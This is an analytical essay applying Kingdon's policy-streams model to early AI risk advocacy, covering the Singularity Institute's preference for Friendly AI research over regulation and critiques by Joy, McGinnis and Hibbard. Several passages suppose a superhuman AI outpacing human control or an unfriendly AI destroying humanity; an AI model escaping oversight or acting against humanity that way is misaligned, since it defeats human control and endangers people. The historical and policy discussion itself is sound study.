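# Research agendas instead of policy proposals in early AI risk advocacy

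## Kingdon's model and the first organised warnings about AI

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, founded the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit, with backing from the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the first organisation to work chiefly on the danger that machines more intelligent than people might pose, and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The Institute responded to this danger with research into how to build "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI whose goals benefit people and continue to do so as the AI changes itself. It did not campaign for laws, and its first long technical work, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), argued against regulation.

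Students of politics have some reason to find that choice odd. In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of why governments take up some issues and ignore others. Many readers concluded from it that campaigners should have a worked-out solution ready before anyone in power is paying attention, because there will be no time to write one afterwards. If that rule holds, an organisation with a research programme and no policy may have slowed its own cause, though the research programme may itself have been the solution. The answer depends largely on what Kingdon found and whom his findings describe.

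### Streams, windows and entrepreneurs

Kingdon started from the "garbage can" model, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972 to describe how universities and similar organisations make decisions. They argued that problems and answers circulate separately in these organisations, and that a choice gets made when the two happen to meet. Answers are already in circulation before anyone identifies a problem for them to solve, often because somebody's job depends on them. Kingdon applied the idea to the US federal government and described three mostly independent streams.

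The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as problems. Officials notice these conditions through indicators (a rising death rate, a rising cost), feedback on existing programmes, and crises and accidents, which Kingdon called focusing events. The size of a problem does not determine whether it gets attention, or what kind. Over five decades, for example, people have understood tobacco as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a harmful product that adults may legally use, and as part of a public health epidemic (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016).

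In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff, budget officials, academics and interest-group analysts work on proposals. Kingdon compared their ideas to molecules in a "primeval soup". In a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, he described how these specialists try out ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings, then revise them in response to the reaction and present them again. This process, called "softening up", takes years and makes experts and officials ready to accept an idea. The politics stream includes elections, changes of administration, pressure from interest groups and what officials take to be the national mood.

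A policy window is a short period in which the streams can join, because a problem has become pressing or political conditions have changed. Some windows open on a schedule. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) reports that Michael Howlett's statistical work on Canada found elections to be the most frequent source of windows. Kingdon gave several reasons why windows close. Officials may feel they have dealt with the matter, or fail to get action and stop trying. The event that opened the window may drop out of the news, or the people who opened it may leave office. A window may also close because nobody has a proposal to offer.

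Policy entrepreneurs invest time, reputation or money in connecting an issue to a solution they favour and getting it adopted. In one of Kingdon's cases, officials in Richard Nixon's health department were looking in 1970 for a response to the rising cost of Medicare and Medicaid. Paul Ellwood, a physician from Minnesota, already had one ready. He proposed prepaid group practices, which existed in parts of the country, under the new name of health maintenance organisations. Nixon put the idea to Congress the next year, and Congress passed a law in 1973. But having a proposal ready is not always enough. Supporters of national health insurance had detailed plans, some of them decades old, and thought Jimmy Carter's election in 1976 had opened a window, yet Congress enacted none of them.

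Kingdon drew on 23 case studies and 247 interviews, which he and his assistants held in four yearly rounds from 1976 to 1979. Mucciaroni, in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, describes the interviews as a panel of participants in federal policy-making, mostly in transportation and health. Kingdon coded entrepreneurs as very or somewhat important in 15 of the 23 cases and as unimportant in 3. The cases included some in which no policy got started, which are needed to show how much having a proposal helps, since every enacted law had one beforehand. The evidence is still limited to one government in one decade, and mostly to two fields in which the federal government already had large departments, budgets and a settled body of experts.

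### Where a ready solution matters

Kingdon distinguished two agendas that popular accounts of the model tend to merge. The governmental agenda is the list of subjects to which officials and the people around them are paying serious attention. The decision agenda is a shorter list of subjects in line for a decision, such as a vote on a bill. A subject can get onto the governmental agenda from the problem stream or the politics stream alone, without a proposal. Kingdon thought its chances of reaching the decision agenda rose sharply when a problem, a proposal and political receptiveness were combined, and that a problem without a proposal seldom got that far.

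Kingdon's warning about timing applies to this later stage. When the window opens, he wrote, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch." Cairney, citing Kingdon, makes a stronger claim. He argues that policymakers will not dwell on a problem they cannot solve, so a well-thought-out solution must exist before their attention turns to it. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since a problem may well hold officials' attention longer if it comes with a solution. But it does not follow that a problem without a solution gets no attention. If officials in the 2000s never regarded catastrophe from AI as a serious subject, a historian using Kingdon's model would look first at the problem and politics streams, including the lack of an alarming indicator or an accident, and only then at the lack of a draft bill.

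Later theorists who accept Kingdon's general picture still disagree about how finished a solution has to be, and by when. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a revision by Nicole Herweg and colleagues (2015) in which the joining happens in two successive steps. In an "agenda window", entrepreneurs bring a problem and an idea together and produce a proposal; in a "decision window", politicians assemble the support to adopt it. Proposals matter earlier in this version than in Kingdon's. In a further revision by Øvald (2024), the agenda window yields only commitments to act, and political bargaining comes afterwards.

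There is also evidence that governments sometimes adopt unfinished solutions. Cairney's example is "prevention" policy in the United Kingdom, the plan to shift public services from reacting to problems towards intervening earlier in people's lives. It had wide support, and ministers committed to it with little discussion of how to deliver it. The result often proved too vague to put into practice. An advocate with only a broad idea might therefore win a government's endorsement but achieve very little.

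Cairney lists several exceptions to the slow softening-up process: a government can import a policy that another country has already tried, advocates can take a proposal to a more sympathetic institution, and a deep crisis can discredit the established experts along with their objections. In a Chinese case, a proposal drew attention because the bureaucracy could not carry it out by its usual routines. These cases weaken the claim that a campaign without a mature proposal must fail. They apply less well to a campaign about a technology that did not yet exist, since no country had a policy on it to copy.

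For proposals that do have to make their way through a community of specialists, Kingdon named five conditions of survival:

- **Technical feasibility.** Specialists must believe that the thing would work if someone tried to carry it out, which usually means that its advocates have gone through the details.
- **Fit with prevailing values.** The proposal must suit what the specialists, and the wider political culture, think government ought to do.
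- **Tolerable cost.** The budget must be able to bear it.
- **Public acceptance.** Specialists ask in advance whether voters, and the groups most affected, would put up with it.
- **Receptive officials.** Some elected decision-maker must be likely to take it up.

A research programme can meet all five conditions, so in Kingdon's terms it can also be a policy proposal. Governments adopt research programmes regularly. Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme for another speculative technology, in January 2000, a few months before Yudkowsky founded the Institute. A research programme becomes a ready solution when someone has said who should do the work and what a government would have to approve. An author working alone can go a long way towards technical feasibility, but the other four conditions depend on other people, and softening up is how they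 are persuaded.

### How well the model has held up

Kingdon's book is among the most cited in the study of public policy, but its citation count is a poor guide to how well its claims have been established. In *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, Cairney and Jones (2016) closely read 41 studies, most of them from a list that a leading proponent of the model had drawn up to show the field at its best. They checked whether each study showed a full grasp of Kingdon's concepts before applying them and, as a higher standard, whether it also connected its findings with wider theory. Few met the higher standard, and some failed the lower one. In a companion review, Michael Jones and colleagues went through 1,933 works that cited Kingdon, found 311 that applied the model, and judged that most used it superficially. Cairney and Jones attribute this partly to how easy the model is to use. A researcher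 can read one book, or a couple of chapters, and write a publishable case study without a codebook or a hypothesis to test.

In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (2024), DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis searched for journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon or the main later statements of the model. They found 3,459, of which 334 had abstracts stating that they applied or tested the model. The number of these studies rose from 19 to 59 a year. About two-thirds concerned health, governance or the environment, while technology was one of many fields that made up the last fifth. DeLeo and colleagues accept the criticism that earlier work lacked rigour and that scholars used the same words in different senses. They propose a common set of hypotheses with agreed ways of measuring the terms, an approach that an international group of researchers has taken up.

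That work is under way, but Signé still counts measurement among the model's four main weaknesses and asks whether the model is a testable theory or a vocabulary for describing what happened. The other three are that it explains long periods of stability badly, that it stops at the agenda and says too little about adoption, and that it leaves social movements and the media in the background. Signé also reports a test of the model on AI. Schiff (2024) found that public discussion of AI on social media led members of the US Congress to pay attention to the subject when the discussion concerned the economy, but not when it concerned AI's ethical implications. This evidence comes from a much later period, and it concerns the framing of the problem, which no draft bill would have changed.

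None of these reviews isolates the effect of having a solution ready. Having one plausibly helps, and many histories of legislation, including Ellwood's, fit that claim. But no one has measured how much a worked-out proposal raises the odds of adoption, so Kingdon's model is more useful for sorting the possible causes of slow uptake than for proving that one of them was decisive.

### The Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2013

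Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Institute to bring about superhuman AI sooner. He had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be benevolent. Over the next few years he gave up that assumption, and the Institute's purpose changed with his views. He published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" in 2004. The latter proposed that an AI act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and thought better. For most of this time he was the Institute's only full-time researcher.

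In 2005 the Institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley. The following year it helped organise the first Singularity Summit, a public conference at Stanford University on the prospect of superhuman AI. The Summit ran annually until 2012. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a website for essays and discussion about reasoning, which brought the Institute many of its later supporters and staff. Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in late 2011 and steered the organisation towards technical papers. In December 2012 the Institute sold the Summit and the "Singularity" name to Singularity University, a separate education company, and in January 2013 it became MIRI. It still had only about a dozen staff at the end of this period.

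Yudkowsky and his colleagues only partly fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs. They committed their time and reputations, and they had a favoured solution. Kingdon also found that successful entrepreneurs were persistent, had some claim to a hearing through expertise, office or the ability to speak for others, and had political connections or negotiating skill. Cairney and Jones describe them as well-informed and well-connected insiders. The Institute was persistent, but Yudkowsky had no university degree and held no official post, and the Institute usually published its views on its own website, in online forums and at the Summit.

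### Governments, funders and researchers

The Institute was not mainly addressing officials. "Uptake", the acceptance of AI risk as a problem to work on, has to be defined differently for each of the three groups whose acceptance might have mattered.

Governments take up an issue when officials give it serious attention and then decide something about it. Evidence of this appears in hearings, official reports, budget lines and laws. Kingdon built his model to describe governments, and its parts assume that there is one. For example, an election can open a policy window, and a legislature can decide on behalf of everyone.

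A funder takes up an issue by paying for work on it. To decide whether to pay, a funder needs a fundable proposal, a plan that names tasks, people and costs. This resembles Kingdon's ready solution, but a private donor can give at any time and needs no majority. Softening up may amount to persuading one person. Cairney notes that entrepreneurs have more control in small settings, where the same few people can define the problem, supply the answer and make the decision. His examples include a Canadian municipal emergency policy that cost $100,000. By analogy, a proposal, whether good or bad, should have had more influence on donors than on Congress.

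AI researchers take up an issue by working on it, or at least by accepting it as a respectable topic for a colleague. Their interest shows in papers, workshops, new posts and public statements. No central body decides for the field. Kingdon's account of specialists trying out ideas on each other describes academic life fairly well, and the garbage can model began with universities, but policy windows have no obvious counterpart in academic research. A researcher choosing a topic wants to know whether the problem is real and whether they can make progress that other researchers will recognise. Researchers might have been able to answer both questions from a precise technical problem, but neither from a bill before Congress.

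## The case for research as the proposal

The Singularity Institute considered legislation early and decided against it. Yudkowsky (2001) gave the reasons in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which devotes about a dozen of its nearly 300 pages to a chapter on policy. In the chapter's headings, he marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus and gave a plus to "selective support", which means speeding up preferred technologies instead of holding back others. Yudkowsky and his colleagues refined this position over the next decade but kept its main conclusion.

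### Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies

Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about the dangers of genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the building of machines on the scale of molecules) in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Wired, 2000). He argued that all three could produce things that copy themselves, so a single accident or malicious act might spread without limit. He thought defensive shields would be as dangerous as the threats. The only realistic course he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

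Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. It reasoned that terrorists or hostile states could easily copy weapons that had taken enormous effort to create. International treaties followed, on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Joy admitted that his own proposal would be harder to enforce, because companies were developing the new technologies for sale and legitimate work would look much like forbidden work. He called verification difficult but not unsolvable. He thought it would require inspections online and in laboratories on an unprecedented scale, as well as new ways to protect trade secrets. Scientists would also need something like a Hippocratic oath and the courage to report violations.

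Joy fitted Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur much better than Yudkowsky did. Joy had co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, and Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, reported that his article was causing a stir and that he had raised its concerns on CNN and at Aspen Institute forums. But Joy had no draft treaty, and he ended the article by saying he was still searching for answers. Yudkowsky was therefore arguing against a principle supported by a precedent, and he never had to address specific clauses. Less absolute positions were available. The inventor Ray Kurzweil agreed that the technologies were inevitable, but in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) he still called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

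### Why Yudkowsky rejected regulation

Yudkowsky did not want Congress to pass the text of *Creating Friendly AI* into law. He expected legislators, or any committee they appointed, to enforce whichever rules sounded most plausible to them. Every mandatory design feature he had heard proposed involved something "unbreakable" or "nontamperable", like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought people proposed such rules because they pictured an AI as a captive that naturally wanted to dominate. His own design aimed at an AI that wanted to be friendly and could correct mistakes in its own goals. Someone thinking in terms of restraint would see that ability as a loophole, so a law might prohibit the features he considered essential to safety.

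He allowed that Congress might learn the theory, but he wanted to see that happen before he made plans that relied on it. He was equally doubtful about a review board of eminent scientists. He conceded that a board that understood less than the average researcher could still do some good if at least one leading project was even less competent. But the board would also impose its ideas on every other project, and he thought this could do more harm than good. An official theory of Friendly AI, even his own, would be harder to improve, because political influence would replace open argument.

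The worry about legislators was reasonable in 2001 because the subject had no community of specialists like the one in Kingdon's policy stream. A congressional committee that wanted expert advice would have had very few people to call. When Yudkowsky later searched the technical literature for his chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he found mostly short, non-technical papers whose only major reference in common was Asimov.

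Yudkowsky's other main argument was that nobody could write a law that guaranteed a Friendly AI and whose observance a court could objectively verify. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Eric Drexler had started to prepare society for nanotechnology, had published safety guidelines for the field. One recommended that any self-replicating device carrying a full description of its own manufacture should encrypt the description, so that a copying error would turn it into random noise. An inspector can check this fairly easily, and with more effort might also check for some features of a Friendly AI. But Yudkowsky's design also depended on the programmers being honest with themselves about their reasons when they told the AI what to value, and he saw no way for an outsider to verify that. He compared a law requiring Friendly AI to one requiring modular code, meaning code built from separable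 parts. Programmers who understand modularity will try to achieve it anyway, while the law can only make the others write code that looks modular.

This objection is good against a law that prescribes how to design an AI but much weaker against regulation in general, because few safety laws guarantee the result they aim at. A driving test, for example, does not guarantee a safe driver. Drug regulators rely on specialists to judge the evidence for a new medicine, so a court need only establish whether the company obtained approval. In 2008 Yudkowsky himself mentioned two laws that a court could apply: one requiring researchers to report publicly how they planned to make their AIs Friendly, and one penalising researchers whose AIs caused damage. He thought these might be enough if the first powerful AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself. If it could, a law that prevented most mistakes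 would not prevent the fatal one. But lowering the chance of a fatal mistake is still worth something, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who shared much of Yudkowsky's concern, argued for regulation.

Yudkowsky wanted outside pressure on AI projects, as long as it was informal. He suggested that people who understood the theory could use a list of design features, test problems and performance measures to judge how well a project was doing. That would have required almost as much agreed expertise as a regulator needs. He saw an advantage in letting researchers ignore judges they disagreed with, but careless researchers could have ignored them too.

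### Whether the best researchers would be the most careful

Instead of law, Yudkowsky relied on what he described as an existing force for safety. He reasoned that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the problems of Friendly AI. He preferred to trust that selection process over a committee. This works only if ability determines which project leads and able people are more careful than others.

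He was unsure how much differences in intelligence affect progress compared with differences in funding and luck. If funding mattered more, he wrote, safety would depend on how widely the AI community had accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. He also expected growing computing power to reduce the understanding needed to build an AI, which would bring less able groups into the race.

The link between ability and care is even weaker. Yudkowsky distinguished the intelligence needed to create AI from the intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary, but he gave no evidence that people with one usually have the other. His own early belief that superhuman AI would be benevolent suggests otherwise. He changed his mind, but an equally gifted person running a company ahead of its competitors might not have.

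There is also a statistical reason to doubt the case for trusting whoever is in front. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) showed that when any one of several well-meaning agents can start an undertaking that affects the rest, and each acts on its own judgement, the undertaking goes ahead more often than it should. They called this the unilateralist's curse. If building a certain AI would be a mistake, and each of ten well-meaning teams independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 per cent. The team that does so will be the one that most underestimated the danger. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas proposed that agents in this position should defer to the group in some way.

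The Institute came to recognise part of the problem. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), a short summary of its position, warned of an arms race that the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win. That is hard to reconcile with the confidence of 2001, unless safety takes so little work that giving it up brings no real advantage. Yudkowsky had in fact expected even a project in a great hurry to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, which would leave a careless rival with little to gain.

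But Yudkowsky also described conditions under which the prediction would fail. With enough computing power, researchers could breed AIs by trial and error instead of designing them, and making such an AI Friendly might then be most of the work. A project that skimped on that work would finish ahead of the others. Yudkowsky thought humanity might survive this if ten leading projects were competing, but not if a hundred were. His reliance on good researchers therefore depended on a forecast about how people would build AI. He offered no plan if the forecast was wrong, beyond hoping that every competent project would take Friendliness seriously.

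### The cost of a failed ban

Yudkowsky's main argument against relinquishment was that nobody could carry it out. Joy had written that "we" must give up these technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. A humanity united enough to give up AI, he argued, could more easily end world hunger. He invited anyone who thought they could turn the whole world away from computing to start with nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. He also argued that computers would keep improving even if the United States and most other countries banned AI. States that ignored the ban would become able to build an AI, then smaller groups, then a single programmer, and eventually someone might create one by accident.

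He also thought a failed ban would do harm by stopping academics from spreading the theory of Friendly AI, driving the remaining projects out of public view and giving the lead to those least likely to care about safety. He was more open to limits on the use of a technology than on its invention. A public backlash might keep human cloning rare and expensive, for instance, even if a few laboratories went ahead. But he thought the first success with AI anywhere would matter too much for a partial ban to help.

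The mailing-list post *Re: Keeping AI at bay* (Yudkowsky, 2001) accused Joy of treating every existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term potential, as equally unacceptable. In the post's example, someone with that attitude would prefer a plan with a 1 per cent chance of removing the risk and a 99 per cent chance of leaving it at 60 per cent over a plan that accepted a 20 per cent risk. The first plan's overall risk is 59.4 per cent (0.99 × 60), nearly three times that of the second.

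The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends mostly on the assumption that failure raises the risk from 20 to 60 per cent. With those figures, a ban would need better than a two-in-three chance of success to be the safer choice. If a failed ban left the risk at 20 per cent, any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile, at least in terms of survival. Yudkowsky gave reasons to think that failure would make things worse, including secrecy and the loss of the lead to less responsible groups, but he had no way of estimating how much worse.

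His correspondent, Eugene Leitl, had asked researchers to hold off until they were ready, which was milder than a permanent ban. Yudkowsky answered that Leitl should first explain why slowing down would reduce the risk, in at least as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it would increase the risk. Yudkowsky had argued that better computers make AI easier to build without making it easier to make Friendly, so the gap between the two widens with time. This is a reason to keep researching Friendliness at full speed, but not a reason against slowing other AI research in the meantime, which would narrow the gap. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could separate the two kinds of research in practice, because a public that feared AI would also be hostile to Friendly AI.

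### Selective support and the size of the group it needs

Selective support needed nobody's permission, and Yudkowsky pointed out that it grows with each person who joins. It also starts to bring benefits before its supporters have any political power, he argued, whereas a campaign for a law may achieve nothing until it has a majority. The Institute ran its own Friendly AI project, tried to persuade other projects to adopt Friendliness and spread its theory as widely as it could. Yudkowsky advised other people to do similar work or to support the Institute, which stood to benefit from that advice.

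Yudkowsky's chapter in the Bostrom and Cirkovic volume turned this preference into a classification of strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group defects, and Yudkowsky considered such strategies unworkable. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the United Nations, to act in a particular way. A local strategy needs enough will, talent and money in one place to accomplish a specific task. Under this scheme, halting a technology usually requires unanimity, slowing it down requires a majority, and speeding up a better one requires only a local effort.

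Yudkowsky thought majoritarian strategies sometimes worked for people who had decades to build a movement and were willing to give their lives to it, but he warned that history books record the few movements that succeeded and leave out the many that did not. Kingdon would have agreed that such movements need time and luck. Yudkowsky considered raising $100 million hard, but vastly easier than bringing about a global political change. That comparison covers only the difficulty of the two tasks, and whether $100 million of research would make the world safe depends on how AI develops.

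Yudkowsky relied on what he called a first-mover effect. He supposed that an AI passing some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself, could become overwhelmingly powerful before any other AI reached the same point. An unfriendly AI could then destroy humanity, while a Friendly one could prevent a hostile AI from emerging or doing harm. A single success by one team would therefore be enough, but it would have to come on the first attempt and before anyone else built AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps in machine intelligence were the most likely course, but admitted that he could not calculate this from a confirmed theory.

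The first-mover effect weakens one advantage Yudkowsky had claimed for selective support. In 2001 he stressed that its benefits begin before it reaches any threshold of political support. The 2008 scenario has a severe technical threshold instead, since a half-finished theory of Friendly AI protects nobody if another team's AI arrives first. Partial research might still help the team that finishes first, if that team reads it and agrees with it.

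Yudkowsky also argued that if he was wrong and AI advanced gradually, the Institute could switch to a strategy of making most AIs Friendly, and that its technical work would remain useful, just as a bridge built for trucks will also carry cars. This is plausible for the technical work, but that work would not prepare a legislature to act, and by his own account a political movement takes decades to build. An organisation that waited for clear signs of gradual progress before turning to politics might have neither a proposal nor allies when an opportunity to change policy arose. His argument for concentrating on research first is strongest if research and politics compete for the same few people, as they did in an institute with one full-time researcher.

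Yudkowsky considered a restriction on using supercomputers for AI research. He thought the benefit was dubious and expected the entire AI community to fight it, though he would not have spent much effort opposing it himself. He wrote that regulators might effectively control a small number of extremely expensive machines, but that ordinary computers, unlike enriched uranium, were everywhere. The leading AI developers of the 2020s depended on the kind of expensive, concentrated hardware that he thought regulators might be able to control. This somewhat weakens his claim that the raw materials were already beyond anyone's control. Yudkowsky and MIRI later supported international restrictions.

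### McGinnis turns the agenda into a government programme

By 2010 the Institute was stating its case more cautiously. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that AI's benefits, and the competitive advantage it would give, would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce", whereas the 2001 text had called relinquishment implausible to the point of impossibility. They presented Friendly AI as the Institute's primary approach and listed other research it hoped to start, choosing work whose benefits would build up over time. Theoretical computer scientists could study programs that modify themselves while keeping stable goals. Neuroscientists could investigate whether copying the brain of a person with known motives was a safer route to AI. Other researchers could model how AI might develop, or look for better methods of forecasting and of international cooperation, which brought politics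 back as a subject for research. The Institute said it was too small to do all this itself and invited co-authors, visiting fellows and other collaborators.

None of this asked a government to act, but John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, did so the same year. *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010) argued that the United States should support research into Friendly AI instead of prohibiting or heavily regulating AI. His case against relinquishment resembled Yudkowsky's, with more attention to international relations. He argued that countries would not give up computing unilaterally because it gives them military advantages. A treaty would be harder to verify than nuclear disarmament, because a nuclear bomb requires substantial infrastructure and AI research "can be done in a garage". He also thought Joy's oath would fail, because many scientists would not share Joy's forecast,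 governments would not let their scientists honour the oath, and even willing scientists could not tell in advance which discoveries would lead to dangerous AI.

McGinnis proposed that the government support Friendly AI through research grants, on the model of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. He recognised that the government did not know enough to write clear requirements for a Friendly AI project, or even to define the finished product. That ruled out both detailed rules and a prize, since a prize works best with a clearly measurable goal. Under his proposal, panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects designed both to advance AI and to provide suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and cheap, and the government could expand it if it produced results.

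Yudkowsky's complaint about committees applies to these panels as well, because reviewers can also be taken in by whatever sounds plausible. But a mistaken grant costs the government some money and leaves other researchers free to pursue a better idea, while a mistaken law binds everyone. McGinnis noted that his recommendation differed from the Institute's: he read *Creating Friendly AI* as favouring a hands-off approach by government, whereas he thought public money could help Friendly AI outpace less friendly versions. Yudkowsky's objections to regulation don't rule out a grant programme, and selective government support would have been a natural extension of selective support by donors.

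McGinnis did not share the Institute's view of the danger. He called the fear of uncontrollable machines overblown and thought that an AI's indifference to human welfare would be much easier to cure than malice. A large part of his case was that AI would help governments assess the risks and benefits of other fast-moving technologies. He also favoured robots on the battlefield. People in Kingdon's policy stream often support the same solution for different reasons, but here the difference affected the design of the programme. The grants would have gone to projects that made AI more capable as well as safer. Greater capability would serve McGinnis's aim of better analysis, but it would worry anyone who feared that capability would outrun safety.

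McGinnis's essay still meets several of Kingdon's conditions for a proposal that can survive among specialists. Peer-reviewed grant programmes already existed, funding research was an accepted federal task, and the initial cost would have been low. But McGinnis did not name an agency, a sum or an official who wanted the programme. He also did not say where the reviewers would come from, when few scientists had worked on the problem.

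## The case for regulation and a public movement

Yudkowsky and McGinnis both trusted researchers, although McGinnis wanted the government to fund them. Bill Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and wrote software for visualising scientific data, thought that researchers would not have the final say. In 2002 he published a book on superhuman AI, which mainly argued that the public needed to understand and control it. On 9 May 2003 he posted a critique of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) to two mailing lists. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called the institute's neglect of politics a "fundamental error".

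### Who would choose the AI's values

Hibbard expected individual researchers to have the breakthrough ideas, and many of them to want an AI that served everyone. But he thought wealthy organisations would get the ideas, because researchers would publish them, sell them or develop them as employees. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not on researchers' $5,000 desktop machines, and the owners of those expensive computers would choose what the AIs valued. Companies would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power.

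A government might also seize the work. *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) gave the example of George Davida, a Milwaukee computer scientist who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, the US government threatened him with prison if he continued or publicised his work. Hibbard thought the Institute could expect the same if it ever succeeded.

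He proposed a public movement like the consumer and environmental movements, strong enough to make elected governments regulate AI. An agency would monitor AI development and enforce the rules, much as other agencies did for cars, household chemicals and pollution.

This criticism exposed a gap in Yudkowsky's reliance on the best researchers, because even if the ablest were also the most careful, their employers could overrule them. Yudkowsky replied within a day that few people want to destroy the world and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. He thought that anyone crude enough to build an AI for profit or conquest would not understand AI well enough to make it pursue even that goal, and that anyone who could give an AI whatever values they chose could also give it values that represented humanity fairly. He therefore saw a technical problem that almost everyone would get wrong,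 not a conflict of interest for voters to settle.

But an owner who could choose fair values might still not want to. Yudkowsky answered with a guess about character, saying he found it hard to believe that anyone capable of mastering the subject would use it for something "so small and mean". His point about accidents doesn't count against regulation either, since most safety regulation is meant to prevent accidents. He also agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, which gave governments a reason to track them whether their owners were greedy or careless.

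### How much time a regulator would have

Yudkowsky listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making and that he rejected. One was that AI would improve gradually throughout society, with no single project leaping ahead. Another was that government employees could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. Hibbard denied saying that any of this would be easy, but pointed out that people already expected government employees to judge the safety of nuclear plants. Durant Schoon, a list member who sided with Yudkowsky, concluded that no regulatory guidelines could help if an AI's intelligence rose too fast for anyone to control. Ben Goertzel, who had an AI project of his own, thought the main dispute was over how fast the change would happen.

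On 26 May Hibbard wrote that the first intelligent machines might be decades away. He thought the "singularity", when machine intelligence would start to increase very quickly, would come years or decades after that, because even a very capable machine would need to learn from experience. He expected the public to become frightened and politicians to respond when machines began to surprise people with their intelligence. Politicians would either regulate AI or try to ban it, since they would no more leave it unregulated than they would nuclear power. Until then, he wrote, regulation would be "counter-productive".

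In Kingdon's terms, Hibbard was predicting a policy window. His case was therefore less demanding than it looked. People had to work out what Congress should do later, but Congress did not have to act in 2003, and legislators would have years to learn the subject. If Schoon's scenario was right, though, the window might never open.

Hibbard also answered the objection that rules would slow down law-abiding projects and let an outlaw win. He argued that an outlaw would have to hide its computers and staff, while the government could support safe AI on a scale no private group could match. He cited the US defence budget of $400 billion a year to show how much a government could spend. His answer was weaker for countries that refused to regulate. He called this "a disturbing problem" and hoped that democracies would build safe AI first because they were richer.

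### The draft of 29 May 2003

On the day of that forecast, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". Hibbard also had to believe that the regulation would improve the chances of a safe outcome if the government tried to enforce it. Yudkowsky said that no previous advocate of regulation had met this challenge. Three days later Hibbard posted a draft.

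Hibbard's one-sentence rule required any artefact that learned, and that could perform at least N mathematical operations per second, to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. He had in mind reinforcement learning, in which a system gradually learns to act in ways that bring it more reward. The reinforcement value is what the system is rewarded for. He defined learning broadly, as any change over time in how a system responds to its inputs. To measure happiness, experts in human behaviour would train a program on examples until it could recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

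Hibbard guessed that N should be about 10^15. He wanted a number high enough to exclude ordinary applications such as weather forecasting and low enough to cover any machine much more intelligent than a person. He linked to a photograph of a Japanese supercomputer as an example of the kind of facility where he expected machine intelligence to appear. That computer could perform 4 × 10^13 operations per second, one twenty-fifth of his threshold. Owners of harmless learning systems above the threshold could apply for individual exemptions, and inspectors would check how they used the machines. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

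He offered two versions of the enforcement. In the strict one, only a government project could develop learning machines above the threshold, just as only the government could build nuclear weapons. The project could include private contractors and competing designs, and its resources would draw talented people away from illegal work. In the looser version, the government would also license outside projects and place inspectors in their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying. In both versions, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee design reviews.

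Hibbard proposed finding illegal projects by watching computer chips and expert designers. Since chip factories were much less widespread than chips, the control could be added during manufacturing, to every chip faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N. The chip would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on a single closely connected problem, and would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Alternatively, the government could ban open sales of such chips and restrict them to certified computing centres. Police could also recruit informers, since ambitious projects involve many people, who may quarrel or take bribes. Treaties would ban military use of learning machines above the threshold. They would also set up bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to coordinate regulation and inspection abroad.

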